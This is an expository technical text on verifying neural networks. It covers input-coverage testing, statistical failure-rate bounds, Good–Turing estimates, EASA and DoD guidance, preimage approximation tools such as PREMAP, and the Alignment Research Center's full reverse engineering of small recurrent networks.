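The main objection to input coverage is that the tester's categories may not match the distinctions the network makes. A radiologist might sort X-rays by age, sex and disease while the network relies on whether a chest drain is visible. Similarly, suppose a tester sorts the inputs of the one-input toy network into small (below 1), medium (1 to 2) and large (above 2). The tests 0.8, 1.2 and 2.2 cover all three categories and the network classifies them correctly, but it misclassifies every input above 2.5.

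Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, reply that testers can treat their categories as provisional. They call inputs with the same combination of categories "believed equivalent" as long as all tests of that combination have had the same result. When a new test has a different result, the developers look for the reason. If they built the network wrongly, they fix it. Otherwise, the categories are too coarse and the developers refine them.

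Cheng and Yan give the example of a network that detects vehicles ahead, which might work in every daytime test and then miss a white truck in heavy snow. The tester can add snow as a new condition, or split "vehicle ahead" into white vehicles and others. In the toy network, a failure at x = 3 contradicts the pass at x = 2.2, so the tester might split "large" at 2.6. A later failure at 2.55 would require another split, and repeated splits would approach the true boundary at 2.5.

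A tester can refine the conditions and keep the existing tests. Suppose a test set has full pairwise coverage of ten yes/no conditions, and the tester splits one value of one condition in two. The other nine conditions have 18 values in total. Each of these already appears in a test with at least one half of the split value, so at most 18 new tests restore full pairwise coverage. Restoring coverage of every combination of the ten conditions could take 512 new tests.

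This procedure has three limitations. It starts only after the tester has found a test that exposes a contradiction. It also needs more than one test in a combination, so a tester who places a single test in each of the 1,024 combinations will never see a contradiction. Finally, a tester can remove any contradiction by giving the conflicting input a category of its own, without learning anything about similar inputs. Cheng and Yan try to prevent this by examining the input's nearest neighbours among the existing tests, as well as small changes to the input, so that a new category covers a region rather than a single point.

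Under believed equivalence, the homogeneity premise is therefore a hypothesis that tests can refute but not prove. The refined categories still may not match the distinctions the network makes, so some researchers look for categories inside the network, among the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from its activations.

### Predicting results for untested combinations

A tester can also measure the share of inputs in a combination that the network gets right, instead of assuming that they all have the same result. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) do this for changes such as blur, contrast and zoom, each at several levels of severity. For a given combination, their tool applies the changes to every image in a labelled test set and calculates the network's accuracy.

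Three kinds of change with six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, give 216 combinations. One has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. TestifAI measures accuracy on the combinations with at most two changes and predicts it for those with three. If the changes acted independently, accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate changes would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three. Since changes often interact, the tool instead trains a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, on the results for one and two changes.

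On five image and text classification tasks, the predictions for three and four changes had an aggregate error of less than 7%, and the method ran the network 60–80% fewer times. But aggregate accuracy is an average over combinations, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. A network could also fail only when three particular changes coincide, and results for pairs might not reveal it. The predictions are therefore more useful for estimating how well a network copes with poor conditions overall than for ruling out a specific dangerous combination.

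### How many passed tests limit the failure rate

Accuracy on a test set is an estimate of accuracy in use, and statistics can put a limit on its error without any list of parts. Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use. If a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source, the chance that all of them pass is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

This chance falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. If n random tests all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Here, 95% confidence means that a network with a failure rate of 3/n or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

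Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 tests with no failures, 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, and 1 in a million takes about three million. One failure among the n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network. They don't depend on the homogeneity premise either, because the tester draws no conclusion about any particular untested input.

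The limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the network receives in use. If a tester draws 30,000 random numbers between 0 and 2 for the toy network and all of them pass, the failure rate seems to be below 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of the inputs in use are above 2.5, where the network fails, the true rate is 10%. Tests that a tool generated to raise coverage are not a random sample of use, and neither are the six tests that cover ten conditions pairwise. The limit also does not apply to an attacker, who would choose inputs on which the network fails.

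The limit on the failure rate is much weaker for small groups. If 1% of patients have an unusual form of a disease, 30,000 random tests include about 300 patients with that form. Even if every test passes, the limit for that group is 1%, a hundred times the overall limit. Lowering the group's limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about three million random tests, or 30,000 drawn from that group alone.

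The tester must also know the right answer for every test. Once developers use the failures to improve the network, the tester needs a new sample, since the network may pass the old tests only because it was fitted to them. Random testing becomes impractical for very rare failures. Ruling out the toy program's single bad value among 4.3 billion would take about 13 billion random tests, which is one reason some researchers try to deduce failure rates from a network's weights instead.

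### Estimating how much the tests have not reached

Random tests can also show how often new kinds of input will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, requires a list of parts and a count of how many tests fall in each. If N₁ is the number of parts that contain exactly one of n random tests, then

$$P(\text{next input falls in an untested part}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

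We can see why by removing one test. Its part is then untested if and only if no other test fell there, which is true for a share N₁/n of the tests. Since the tests are random draws, the next input should land in an untested part with about the same probability.

Suppose 1,000 random road images fall into 210 of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions, and 40 combinations contain exactly one image. Combinatorial coverage is only 20.5%, but the Good–Turing estimate of the share of inputs in use that belong to untested combinations is 40/1,000, or 4%, so about 96% belong to combinations that the tests have reached. The two figures differ because coverage counts every combination equally, including those that rarely or never occur.

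The same contrast appears in the aircraft data. The 1.97 million states reached 6,455 combinations, so at most 6,455 combinations could contain exactly one state, and the Good–Turing estimate cannot exceed 0.33%. Yet 96.6% of the combinations on the list contained no states. Because the states came from simulations for earlier projects rather than random draws from real flights, the low estimate describes what more of the same simulations would produce and gives no reassurance about real flights.

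The result also depends on the list of parts. Grouping Ma and colleagues' 5,000 photographs by their most active neurons produced 4,999 groups, 4,998 of which contained a single photograph. Good–Turing would give a 99.96% chance that the next photograph falls in a new group. If a tester sorted the same photographs into "indoor" and "outdoor", with many in each, the estimate would be zero. Neither estimate alone shows whether the tests are sufficient, because the method doesn't measure how good the list is.

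Under the homogeneity premise, a network that passed every test could fail only in untested parts, so the Good–Turing estimate would also indicate the highest likely failure rate. Without the premise, the network may also fail in parts the tests have reached. In the road example, if all 1,000 images pass, the 3/n rule directly gives a limit of 0.3%, well below the 4% from Good–Turing. The main advantage of Good–Turing is that it does not require correct answers. A tester can sort thousands of unlabelled images by weather and lighting, estimate how much of the traffic is still new, and decide whether to collect more before paying anyone to label them.

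### What official guidance asks for

Current guidance asks for both coverage and representative data. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells government test teams that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It says teams should check whether the data "fully cover the intended mission space" and whether they are statistically representative of relevant labels or events. Developers commonly set aside 10–30% of the training data for testing, and the guidebook suggests checking that this portion is at least as diverse and complete as the rest. It also recommends monitoring systems after deployment with updated data, because performance can change as conditions do. An upper bound on the failure rate calculated from last year's sample may not hold under this year's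 conditions. When the guidebook appeared, the Department had issued no official guidance on how to meet its requirement to verify, validate and accredit the data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency goes into more detail in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning (EASA, 2024). It says applicants should define the operating conditions of the AI component and review whether the data sets are complete with respect to them. One example it gives is dividing the space of operating parameters into boxes and analysing how many data points each contains, the method that Stefani and colleagues develop. The agency does not present this as sufficient. It expects reviewers to judge completeness case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement, and notes that nobody could list every possible background in an image.

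EASA wants evidence that the data are representative, meaning that they are independent samples from the right distribution. It also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a model might perform in use than in development. One kind of limit uses the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. For a VC dimension of one million and a million training examples, the formula in the concept paper allows a gap of about 83 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. The agency acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks. It points to limits from the testing phase as an alternative, though these require a large test set. The 3/n rule is a simple example.

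These texts are guidance, and European rules are still developing. EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this as a first step, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's 2026 outline of its approach still includes controls on the quality and representativeness of data.

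Completeness and representativeness can conflict within a single test set. If a dangerous combination occurs once in 100,000 inputs, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 74% chance of containing no example of it. Testers can add the missing examples deliberately, but the set is then no longer a random sample of use, and the 3/n rule does not apply to it as a whole. They can avoid the conflict by keeping a random set for estimating the failure rate and a separate set for rare combinations. They could also measure the failure rate in each combination and weight it by how often that combination occurs in use. That requires knowing the frequencies, and EASA names the lack of reliable information about them as one of the major difficulties in judging whether data are complete.

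## Computing every input that leads to one class

Random sampling gives a tester a failure rate but does not show where the failures are. The weights determine the network's answer on every possible input, so in principle a tester could start from a class and work backwards to the complete set of inputs that the network assigns to it. This means checking four cases for a network with two hidden neurons, but with a few hundred there can be too many cases for any computer to check, so researchers approximate the set instead.

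### Working backwards through the layers

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. For a network f and a set of outputs O,

$$f^{-1}(O) = \{x : f(x) \in O\}.$$

If O contains every list of scores in which class c has the highest score, its preimage is the decision region of c. Researchers usually consider only the inputs inside a box, such as pixel values between 0 and 1.

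Class c comes first when its score is higher than each rival's, which gives one linear inequality per rival. These can be written together as Cy > 0, where y is the list of scores and each row of C subtracts one rival's score from the score of c. The computation carries the inequalities back through the network:

1. Replace y with the formula for the last layer, Wh + b. The inequalities now apply to h, the outputs of the last hidden layer: CWh + Cb > 0.
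2. Choose which neurons in that layer are on. Let z be their totals before the ReLU, and let D be the on-off matrix used earlier for linear pieces. Then h = Dz, so CWDz + Cb > 0. Each neuron also adds an inequality of its own: its total is above zero if it is on, and at most zero if it is off.
3. Replace z with the formula for the layer that produced it, and repeat until the inequalities apply to the input.
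4. Do this for every choice of on and off neurons, and discard the choices whose inequalities no input can satisfy. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, checks this quickly.

Each remaining choice gives one polytope, and the preimage is the union of these polytopes.

The two-input network from the first section has neurons p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and class A wins when 2p − 2q − 1 > 0. Its four cases are:

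| p | q | A wins when | Inputs in the preimage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 4x₂ − 3 > 0 | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > 0.75 |
| on | off | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 > 0 | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 |
| off | on | −2(x₁ − x₂) − 1 > 0 | none, because x₁ > x₂ |
| off | off | −1 > 0 | none |

The preimage of A therefore consists of two polytopes, which form the wedge described earlier. For the one-input network, the same procedure gives the three polytopes found earlier for A.

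### How many cases there are

A network with N hidden neurons has 2ᴺ on-off patterns, but with few inputs most of them cannot occur. The flat boundaries of n neurons in a single hidden layer divide a space of d dimensions into at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

pieces. For 20 neurons and two inputs, that is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, compared with about a million patterns. Depth raises the limit, because every layer can cut each existing piece again. Two layers of ten neurons could produce up to 56 × 56 = 3,136 pieces.

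The formula gives no such reduction when a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, as small image classifiers do, because it then equals 2ⁿ. Serra and colleagues (2018) counted the linear pieces of digit classifiers exactly, but only for networks with 22 hidden neurons. They described each network as a set of linear constraints with a 0-or-1 variable for every neuron, and used a solver to find every combination of zeros and ones that some input produces. With 22 neurons there are at most 2²² combinations, or about 4.2 million, and each extra neuron can double the number.

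Typical networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved that a randomly initialised network with N neurons and d inputs has, on average, at most roughly Nᵈ patterns, however many layers it has. In the paper's experiments, this remained a good guide during training. For 1,000 neurons and two inputs, Nᵈ is a million, compared with a maximum of about 10³⁰¹. For 1,000 neurons and the 784 pixels of a digit, Nᵈ is about 10²³⁵², which is above the 2ᴺ limit, so the bound is not useful.

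The count also depends on the definition of a piece. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in the literature. Some count activation patterns, as here. Others depend only on the function the network computes, so a neuron that switches without changing the overall formula does not start a new piece. One of their example networks, with two inputs and six neurons, has seven, five, four or three pieces depending on the definition.

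### What complexity theory rules out

In general, there is probably no efficient way to count the pieces, even without listing them. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. An efficient method would therefore also efficiently count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as the ways to satisfy a logical formula.

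With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network's function has more than one piece. The proof turns a logical formula into a network, and it is worth following because it also shows why preimages are hard. Take the formula "not x₁, and also x₁ or x₂", and represent true as 1 and false as 0, so that each assignment is a corner of a square. Let dist(x) be the distance from x₁ to the nearer of 0 and 1, plus the same distance for x₂. The network computes

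$$f(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.4 - \text{dist}(x) - \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)\bigr).$$

The last two terms are penalties for breaking each half of the formula. At (0, 1), which satisfies both halves, the penalty is 0 and f = 0.4. At each of the other three corners the penalty is 1, so f = 0. The distance term makes f zero away from the corners. The same construction works for any formula, with a smaller constant than 0.4 if there are more variables. The network outputs zero everywhere exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied, which means the preimage of "output above zero" is empty. A tester who could always tell whether a preimage was empty could therefore tell whether a given formula can be satisfied.

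A rough estimate of the number of pieces is no easier to compute. For networks with three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues adapt the construction so that a network with n inputs has one piece if the formula has no solution and at least 2ⁿ + 1 pieces if it has a solution. Even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 2ⁿ would therefore be enough to tell whether the formula has a solution. These results for deeper networks apply to the four definitions based on the function, not to activation patterns. Every network has more than one activation pattern unless its first layer ignores the input, so it is trivial to decide whether a network has more than one.

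Counting failures is similarly difficult. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, ask how many inputs in a box violate a safety property. Their exact method uses a verifier, a program that either finds an input with a given property or proves that there is none, to check whether the box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise, the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In a small example with two input variables, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs (87.7%) were unsafe. Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

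The bounds do not all rest on the same assumption:

| Task | Hidden layers | Result | An efficient method is impossible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the pieces exactly | 1 | #P-hard | #P counting problems have no efficient method |
| Decide whether the function has more than one piece | 2 or more | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Estimate the number of pieces within a factor of 2ⁿ | 3 or more | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
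| Count the unsafe inputs | any number | #P-complete | #P counting problems have no efficient method |

Stargalla and colleagues also gave a stronger bound for networks with at least two hidden layers. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the running time for deciding or counting must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Under that hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation that month, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", whose core algorithm one of its Claude models had found. The stronger bound therefore no longer rules out a faster way to count pieces, though the refutation alone does not provide one. The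 results in the table do not depend on the hypothesis.

These results all concern the worst case. A network built from a logical formula may be much harder to analyse than one trained to recognise digits, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms that work on trained networks.

### Bounding the preimage with linear functions

An approximate preimage can still come with a guarantee. An under-approximation contains only inputs that the network assigns to the class, though it may miss some, while an over-approximation contains all such inputs but may include others. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that computes both.

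PREMAP avoids most of the on-off choices by replacing ReLUs with straight lines. Suppose a neuron's total z lies between l and u for all inputs in a box. If l is positive or u is negative, the neuron never switches within the box and is already linear. Otherwise its output lies between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l},$$

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Putting these lines through all the layers gives a linear function that is never higher than the true difference between two class scores. Wherever that function is positive, the class certainly wins.

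Take the two-input network in the box where x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 2. The total x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so q is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Setting α to 1, p is at least x₁ + x₂ − 1. Therefore

$$2p - 2q - 1 \;\ge\; 2(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - (x_1 - x_2 + 2) - 1 \;=\; x_1 + 3x_2 - 5.$$

Every input in the box that satisfies x₁ + 3x₂ > 5 receives class A. These inputs cover an area of 1.33, and the whole preimage has an area of 2.22, so this single inequality captures 60% of it.

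Splitting the box lets the polytopes cover more of the preimage. If we cut the box at x₁ = 1, q has a narrower range in each half, so the lines fit more closely and the two new polytopes cover 73% of the preimage. If we instead separate the inputs that switch q on from those that leave it off, q is exactly linear on both sides, and the two polytopes cover the entire preimage.

The full algorithm repeats these steps:

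1. Calculate a linear lower bound for each comparison between the chosen class and a rival. The inputs that make all of these bounds positive form a polytope inside the preimage.
2. Adjust the α of each neuron to make the polytope as large as possible.
3. Draw random points to estimate how much of the preimage each polytope still misses, and choose the part of the box with the largest gap.
4. Split that part in two, either by halving the range of one input or by separating the inputs for which one neuron is on from those for which it is off.
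5. Stop when the polytopes capture a chosen share of the preimage, or when the time or number of rounds runs out.

The parts do not overlap, so neither do the polytopes, and their volumes can be added. Stopping early gives a smaller set, but every input in it is still guaranteed to receive the class. The share of the class's inputs that the set captures is estimated from random points. To compute an over-approximation, the tool uses upper bounds instead of lower ones.

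### Network sizes and run times

The first two tasks below are small enough for a comparison with an earlier exact method. The parking network assigns a position to one of four parking lots, and the aircraft networks advise a pilot on avoiding a collision. The networks in the next three tasks control a cart that balances a pole, a spacecraft landing on the moon, and an aircraft rejoining a leader. The last two tasks are to find which altered versions of one digit image the network still classifies correctly. All the figures are for under-approximations by Zhang and colleagues.

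| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Polytopes | Share captured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Aircraft avoidance | 4 | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 128 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Moon landing | 8 | 128 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Aircraft rejoining | 8 | 512 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digit, every pixel altered by up to 0.09 | 784 | 600 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
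| Digit, 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 784 | 600 | 678 | 42.7% | 514 s |

The target was 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the others, so most of the shares only reflect where the program stopped. On the 4 × 4 patch, it ran out of rounds before reaching the target.

The exact method took an average of 53 minutes per class on the parking network, and 1 hour 46 minutes on each aircraft avoidance network. It could not handle the larger controllers. For the four parking classes it found 10, 20, 7 and 15 polytopes. The paper describes the parking network both as one layer of 20 neurons, which could have up to 211 pieces, and as two layers of ten, which could have up to 3,136. The total of 52 is well below either maximum, as one would expect from Hanin and Rolnick's work.

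The amount of computation depends on the size of the box as well as the network. For the rejoining aircraft, widening the range of one input from ±0.1 to ±0.3 raised the number of polytopes from 211 to 677 and the time from 183 to 590 seconds. The controllers' boxes cover only some of the situations that could arise, and the digit results cover only the inputs around a single image, not all the images that a network labels "seven".

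PREMAP2, a successor, extends the method to convolutional networks, which share weights across image positions. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) tested it on traffic-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. Only a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels varied, so at most 108 inputs changed. One network had three layers of 300 neurons each, and the other was convolutional, with 28,800 neurons in its first layer.

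With a ten-minute limit and a 90% target, PREMAP2 finished 85% of the under-approximations on the first network and 70% on the convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36% for the original PREMAP. Most of the improvement came from choosing better neurons to split. PREMAP prioritizes neurons that divide the random points evenly, while PREMAP2 prioritizes those whose straight lines fit badly, since splitting them removes the most error.

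Splitting on neurons suits images but can work poorly when there are few inputs. On the rejoining task with the narrowest range, PREMAP2 split only on neurons and captured 46.5% in ten minutes. The original tool halved input ranges instead and reached 75% in about three minutes, although on different hardware.

### Allowing a small share of wrong inputs

A list can be much shorter if a few wrong inputs are acceptable. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RF-ProVe, which runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees on the results, without examining the weights. A decision tree sorts inputs using a series of tests such as "is x₃ above 0.2?", so the inputs that reach the same end point form a box. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which the network assigned every sampled input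 to the chosen class, and checks them with new random inputs.

By the same reasoning as the rule for passed tests in the previous section, a box of which less than a share R belongs to the class has a chance below Rⁿ of passing n random checks. To keep this chance under δ, the method needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, 1,379 inputs are enough. A box that passes is then at least 99.5% correct by volume, with 99.9% confidence.

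On the rejoining task with the widest range, RF-ProVe captured 90.1% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, and about 0.3% of the volume it returned was wrong. With the same 90% target, PREMAP captured 78.7% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds. Without the new samples, 3.4% of the volume RF-ProVe returned on this task was wrong.

The guarantees are weaker than they look. A box that already contains 1,379 of the original inputs passes without any new samples, even though that box was selected because those inputs agreed. The experiments also do not meet the conditions of the theorem about how much of the preimage the boxes capture. With eight inputs and trees with five levels of questions, the theorem's formula requires more than 10¹⁵ training inputs, and the experiments used 20,000. The reported coverage therefore rests on random sampling, which is reasonable evidence but not a proof.

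The tolerated error also means that the check can miss rare failures. The network that misbehaves only at 0xdeadbeef would pass almost every time, leaving its one bad input inside a box labelled "behave". An under-approximation of the "behave" inputs from PREMAP could not include that input.

### What a tester could do with the list

An exact list would meet two of the three premises behind coverage. There would be finitely many parts, and a tester could find the part that contains a given test by checking each part's inequalities. Path-building experiments could only sample the connected components, but a program could identify them all from the list by grouping polytopes that touch.

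Preimages are most useful when somebody already knows the right answer for a whole region. In an aircraft avoidance example from Zhang and colleagues, the pilot's aircraft is climbing, the other is descending, and the two are moving apart, so the correct advice is always "clear of conflict". In 5.6 seconds, PREMAP found polytopes that fill 90.8% of this region and in which the network always gives that advice. The network may also be right in the remaining 9.2%, but a tester would look there next. An over-approximation could be used to rule out a dangerous command, because no input in a region can trigger the command if the over-approximation of its preimage does not overlap that region.

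The share of the volume that a preimage fills can differ greatly from the share of real inputs that fall inside it. Suppose the one-input toy network receives numbers from 0 to 10. Its failures, all above 2.5, take up 75% of that range, but they would be rare if nearly all real inputs were below 2. The difference is much greater with many inputs. Raising the permitted change to each of a digit's 784 pixels from 0.06 to 0.07 makes the box about 10⁵² times larger, since (7/6)⁷⁸⁴ is about 10⁵². A network could therefore misclassify every image in the smaller box and still have a preimage for the correct class that fills 99.9% of the larger one.

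PREMAP2 can give some inputs more weight than others, which turns volumes into frequencies if the weights match how often each input occurs. Björklund and colleagues used this to compare a small network's income predictions for men and women, with weights from a statistical model of the population. On average, their bounds put the share with a predicted high income at 66.9% or more for men and at 53.2% or less for women. They conclude that the network breaks a fairness limit of 15 percentage points, but these bounds only guarantee a gap of 13.7 points. The weights also made the estimates less precise, because the weighted sample was only as informative as an unweighted sample less than 7% of its size. For photographs, no simple formula gives how often each image occurs in use.

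A polytope of images is also hard to interpret. For a digit, each of PREMAP's polytopes needs at least nine inequalities, one per rival class, each with 784 coefficients and a constant. Writing down the 563 polytopes around one image takes about four million numbers, while the network has fewer than 130,000 weights. None of those numbers corresponds to a visible feature such as a thin stroke or a missing loop. Marzari and colleagues left image data out of their experiments partly because regions of pixel values have no meaning useful for safety analysis. A tester could generate images from a polytope and look at them, but would still need to work out what the network computes to know why it groups them together.

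Finally, the list gives the class the network assigns to each input, which may not be the correct one. In the one-input toy network, dividing each linear piece by class gives seven intervals, three for A and four for B. One test in each interval would expose the failure above 2.5, which most of the neuron-based criteria could miss. But this works only because the network is wrong throughout that interval. If A were also the right answer between 2.5 and 4, a test at 3 would pass. The tester would then have a complete list and a passed test in every interval, even though the network fails on every input above 4.

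## Reverse engineering small networks in full

An exact list of polytopes gives the class of every input but not the reason for it. A tester who knew the rule a network computes could compare it with the intended rule and find where they differ. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to predict a network's behaviour from its weights, has tried to find this rule for trained networks with a few dozen to a few hundred weights. A university student tried to do the same for a much larger network that programmers had built by hand as a puzzle. Both efforts produced real explanations, but each left out something a tester would want.

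### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The center has spent the most time on a family of networks that takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest. For the list 7, 2, 5, the correct output is the third position.

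These networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. If $h_t$ is the list of hidden neuron outputs after t numbers, then reading the next number, $x_t$, gives

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W_{hh}\,h_t + W_{hi}\,x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

After the last number, a final table of weights turns these outputs into one score per position, and the highest score wins.

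The smallest network that the center analyses has two hidden neurons and ten weights, and it reads only two numbers, a and b. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one. A version that the researchers built by hand shows how two neurons can find it. After the first number, the neurons output ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), and the difference between these is always a. After the second number, they output

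$$\text{ReLU}(b - a) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}(a - b).$$

The score for the first position is the first output minus the second, which is b − a. The score for the second position is a − b. The network therefore picks the smaller number every time.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights. On each of its linear pieces, the score for the second position minus the score for the first has the form $c_1 a - c_2 b$, with both coefficients positive. Six pieces cover all possible pairs, three for positive a and three for negative a. In four of them, only one neuron is on at the end, and the sizes of the weights guarantee that the network is right everywhere on the piece. For example, when a is positive and b is much smaller, the second neuron outputs wa − b with w at least 1, which is positive, so the network correctly picks b.

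The other two pieces contain the line where a equals b. There the network changes its answer along the line $b = (c_1/c_2)\,a$, and it is wrong about every pair between that line and the correct one. The two coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048. Two lines whose slopes are close to 1 and differ by 1/2,048 meet at an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, and there are two such wedges, one on each side of the origin. If a and b come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full turn:

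$$\frac{2 \times \frac{1}{4096}}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the rate that the researchers measured.

The calculation also shows that the failures are all pairs of numbers with the same sign that differ by less than about 0.05%, so a tester could write one down immediately. The homogeneity premise holds on four of the six pieces and fails on the other two, and in this case the tester knows which two.

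### Deducing accuracy from the weights

The figure of 1 in 13,000 is a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of a network's accuracy or loss deduced from its weights without running sample inputs. Such estimates can be poor. For a network that chooses between ten positions, one could guess 10% accuracy without looking at the weights. The center therefore checks whether each estimate has a lower average squared error than random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For the ten-weight network, the deduction took a handful of arithmetic operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. By the 3/n rule, 39,000 passed tests in a row would only have put an upper limit of 1 in 13,000 on the error rate.

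The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how mechanistic reasoning differs from sampling. Suppose a network takes n yes-or-no inputs, a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, and a hundred trial inputs all give an output of 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no structural reason for the untested inputs to behave like the tested ones. In coverage terms, a mechanistic method has to derive homogeneity rather than assume it.

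Understanding a network's structure helps most with rare events. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who had established from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

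The center conjectures that every network has an explanation of this kind. Roughly, the explanation should be no longer than the network itself, up to a constant factor, and should let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computation. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, the algorithm must do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. The center seeks an explanation that an algorithm can use, and expects it to be in a formal language and possibly as incomprehensible to people as the weights.

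The center uses a stricter test, which it calls surprise accounting, to judge whether an explanation is complete. Every check that could have come out otherwise adds to a total, measured in bits. Checking the sign of a weight adds one bit, and finding that two coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048 adds eleven. The explanation of the ten-weight network totals 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing the coefficients on the four safe pieces, and 22 for the near-equality on the other two. The center counts a network as fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

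### Thirty-two weights, then 432

Going through the pieces one at a time works when there are six. But in a recurrent network, each extra number in the list acts as another layer, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. The center's 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons and reads ten numbers, which makes 160 on-or-off choices and up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, patterns. Many of these never occur, but the hardness results for counting pieces suggest there is no easy way to find out which. The explanation would also be too long. At 32 bits per weight, the whole network fits into 13,824 bits, so an explanation that used just one bit for each of 20,000 pieces would already be longer than the network.

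A third network, between these two in size, has 32 weights and four hidden neurons and works on lists of three numbers. It is right 98.5% of the time. The Alignment Research Center found approximate symmetries in its weights, which allowed one calculation to replace several. The resulting estimates of the network's accuracy were about as good as those from sampling with the same amount of compute. The researchers believe they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure than for the smaller one. They also used what they had learned to hand-build a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

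The 432-weight network is right 95.3% of the time, and here the researchers looked for meaningful quantities in the neurons instead of listing pieces. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two previous outputs, and neuron 4 outputs the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. For the list 3, 1, 5 they give:

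| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

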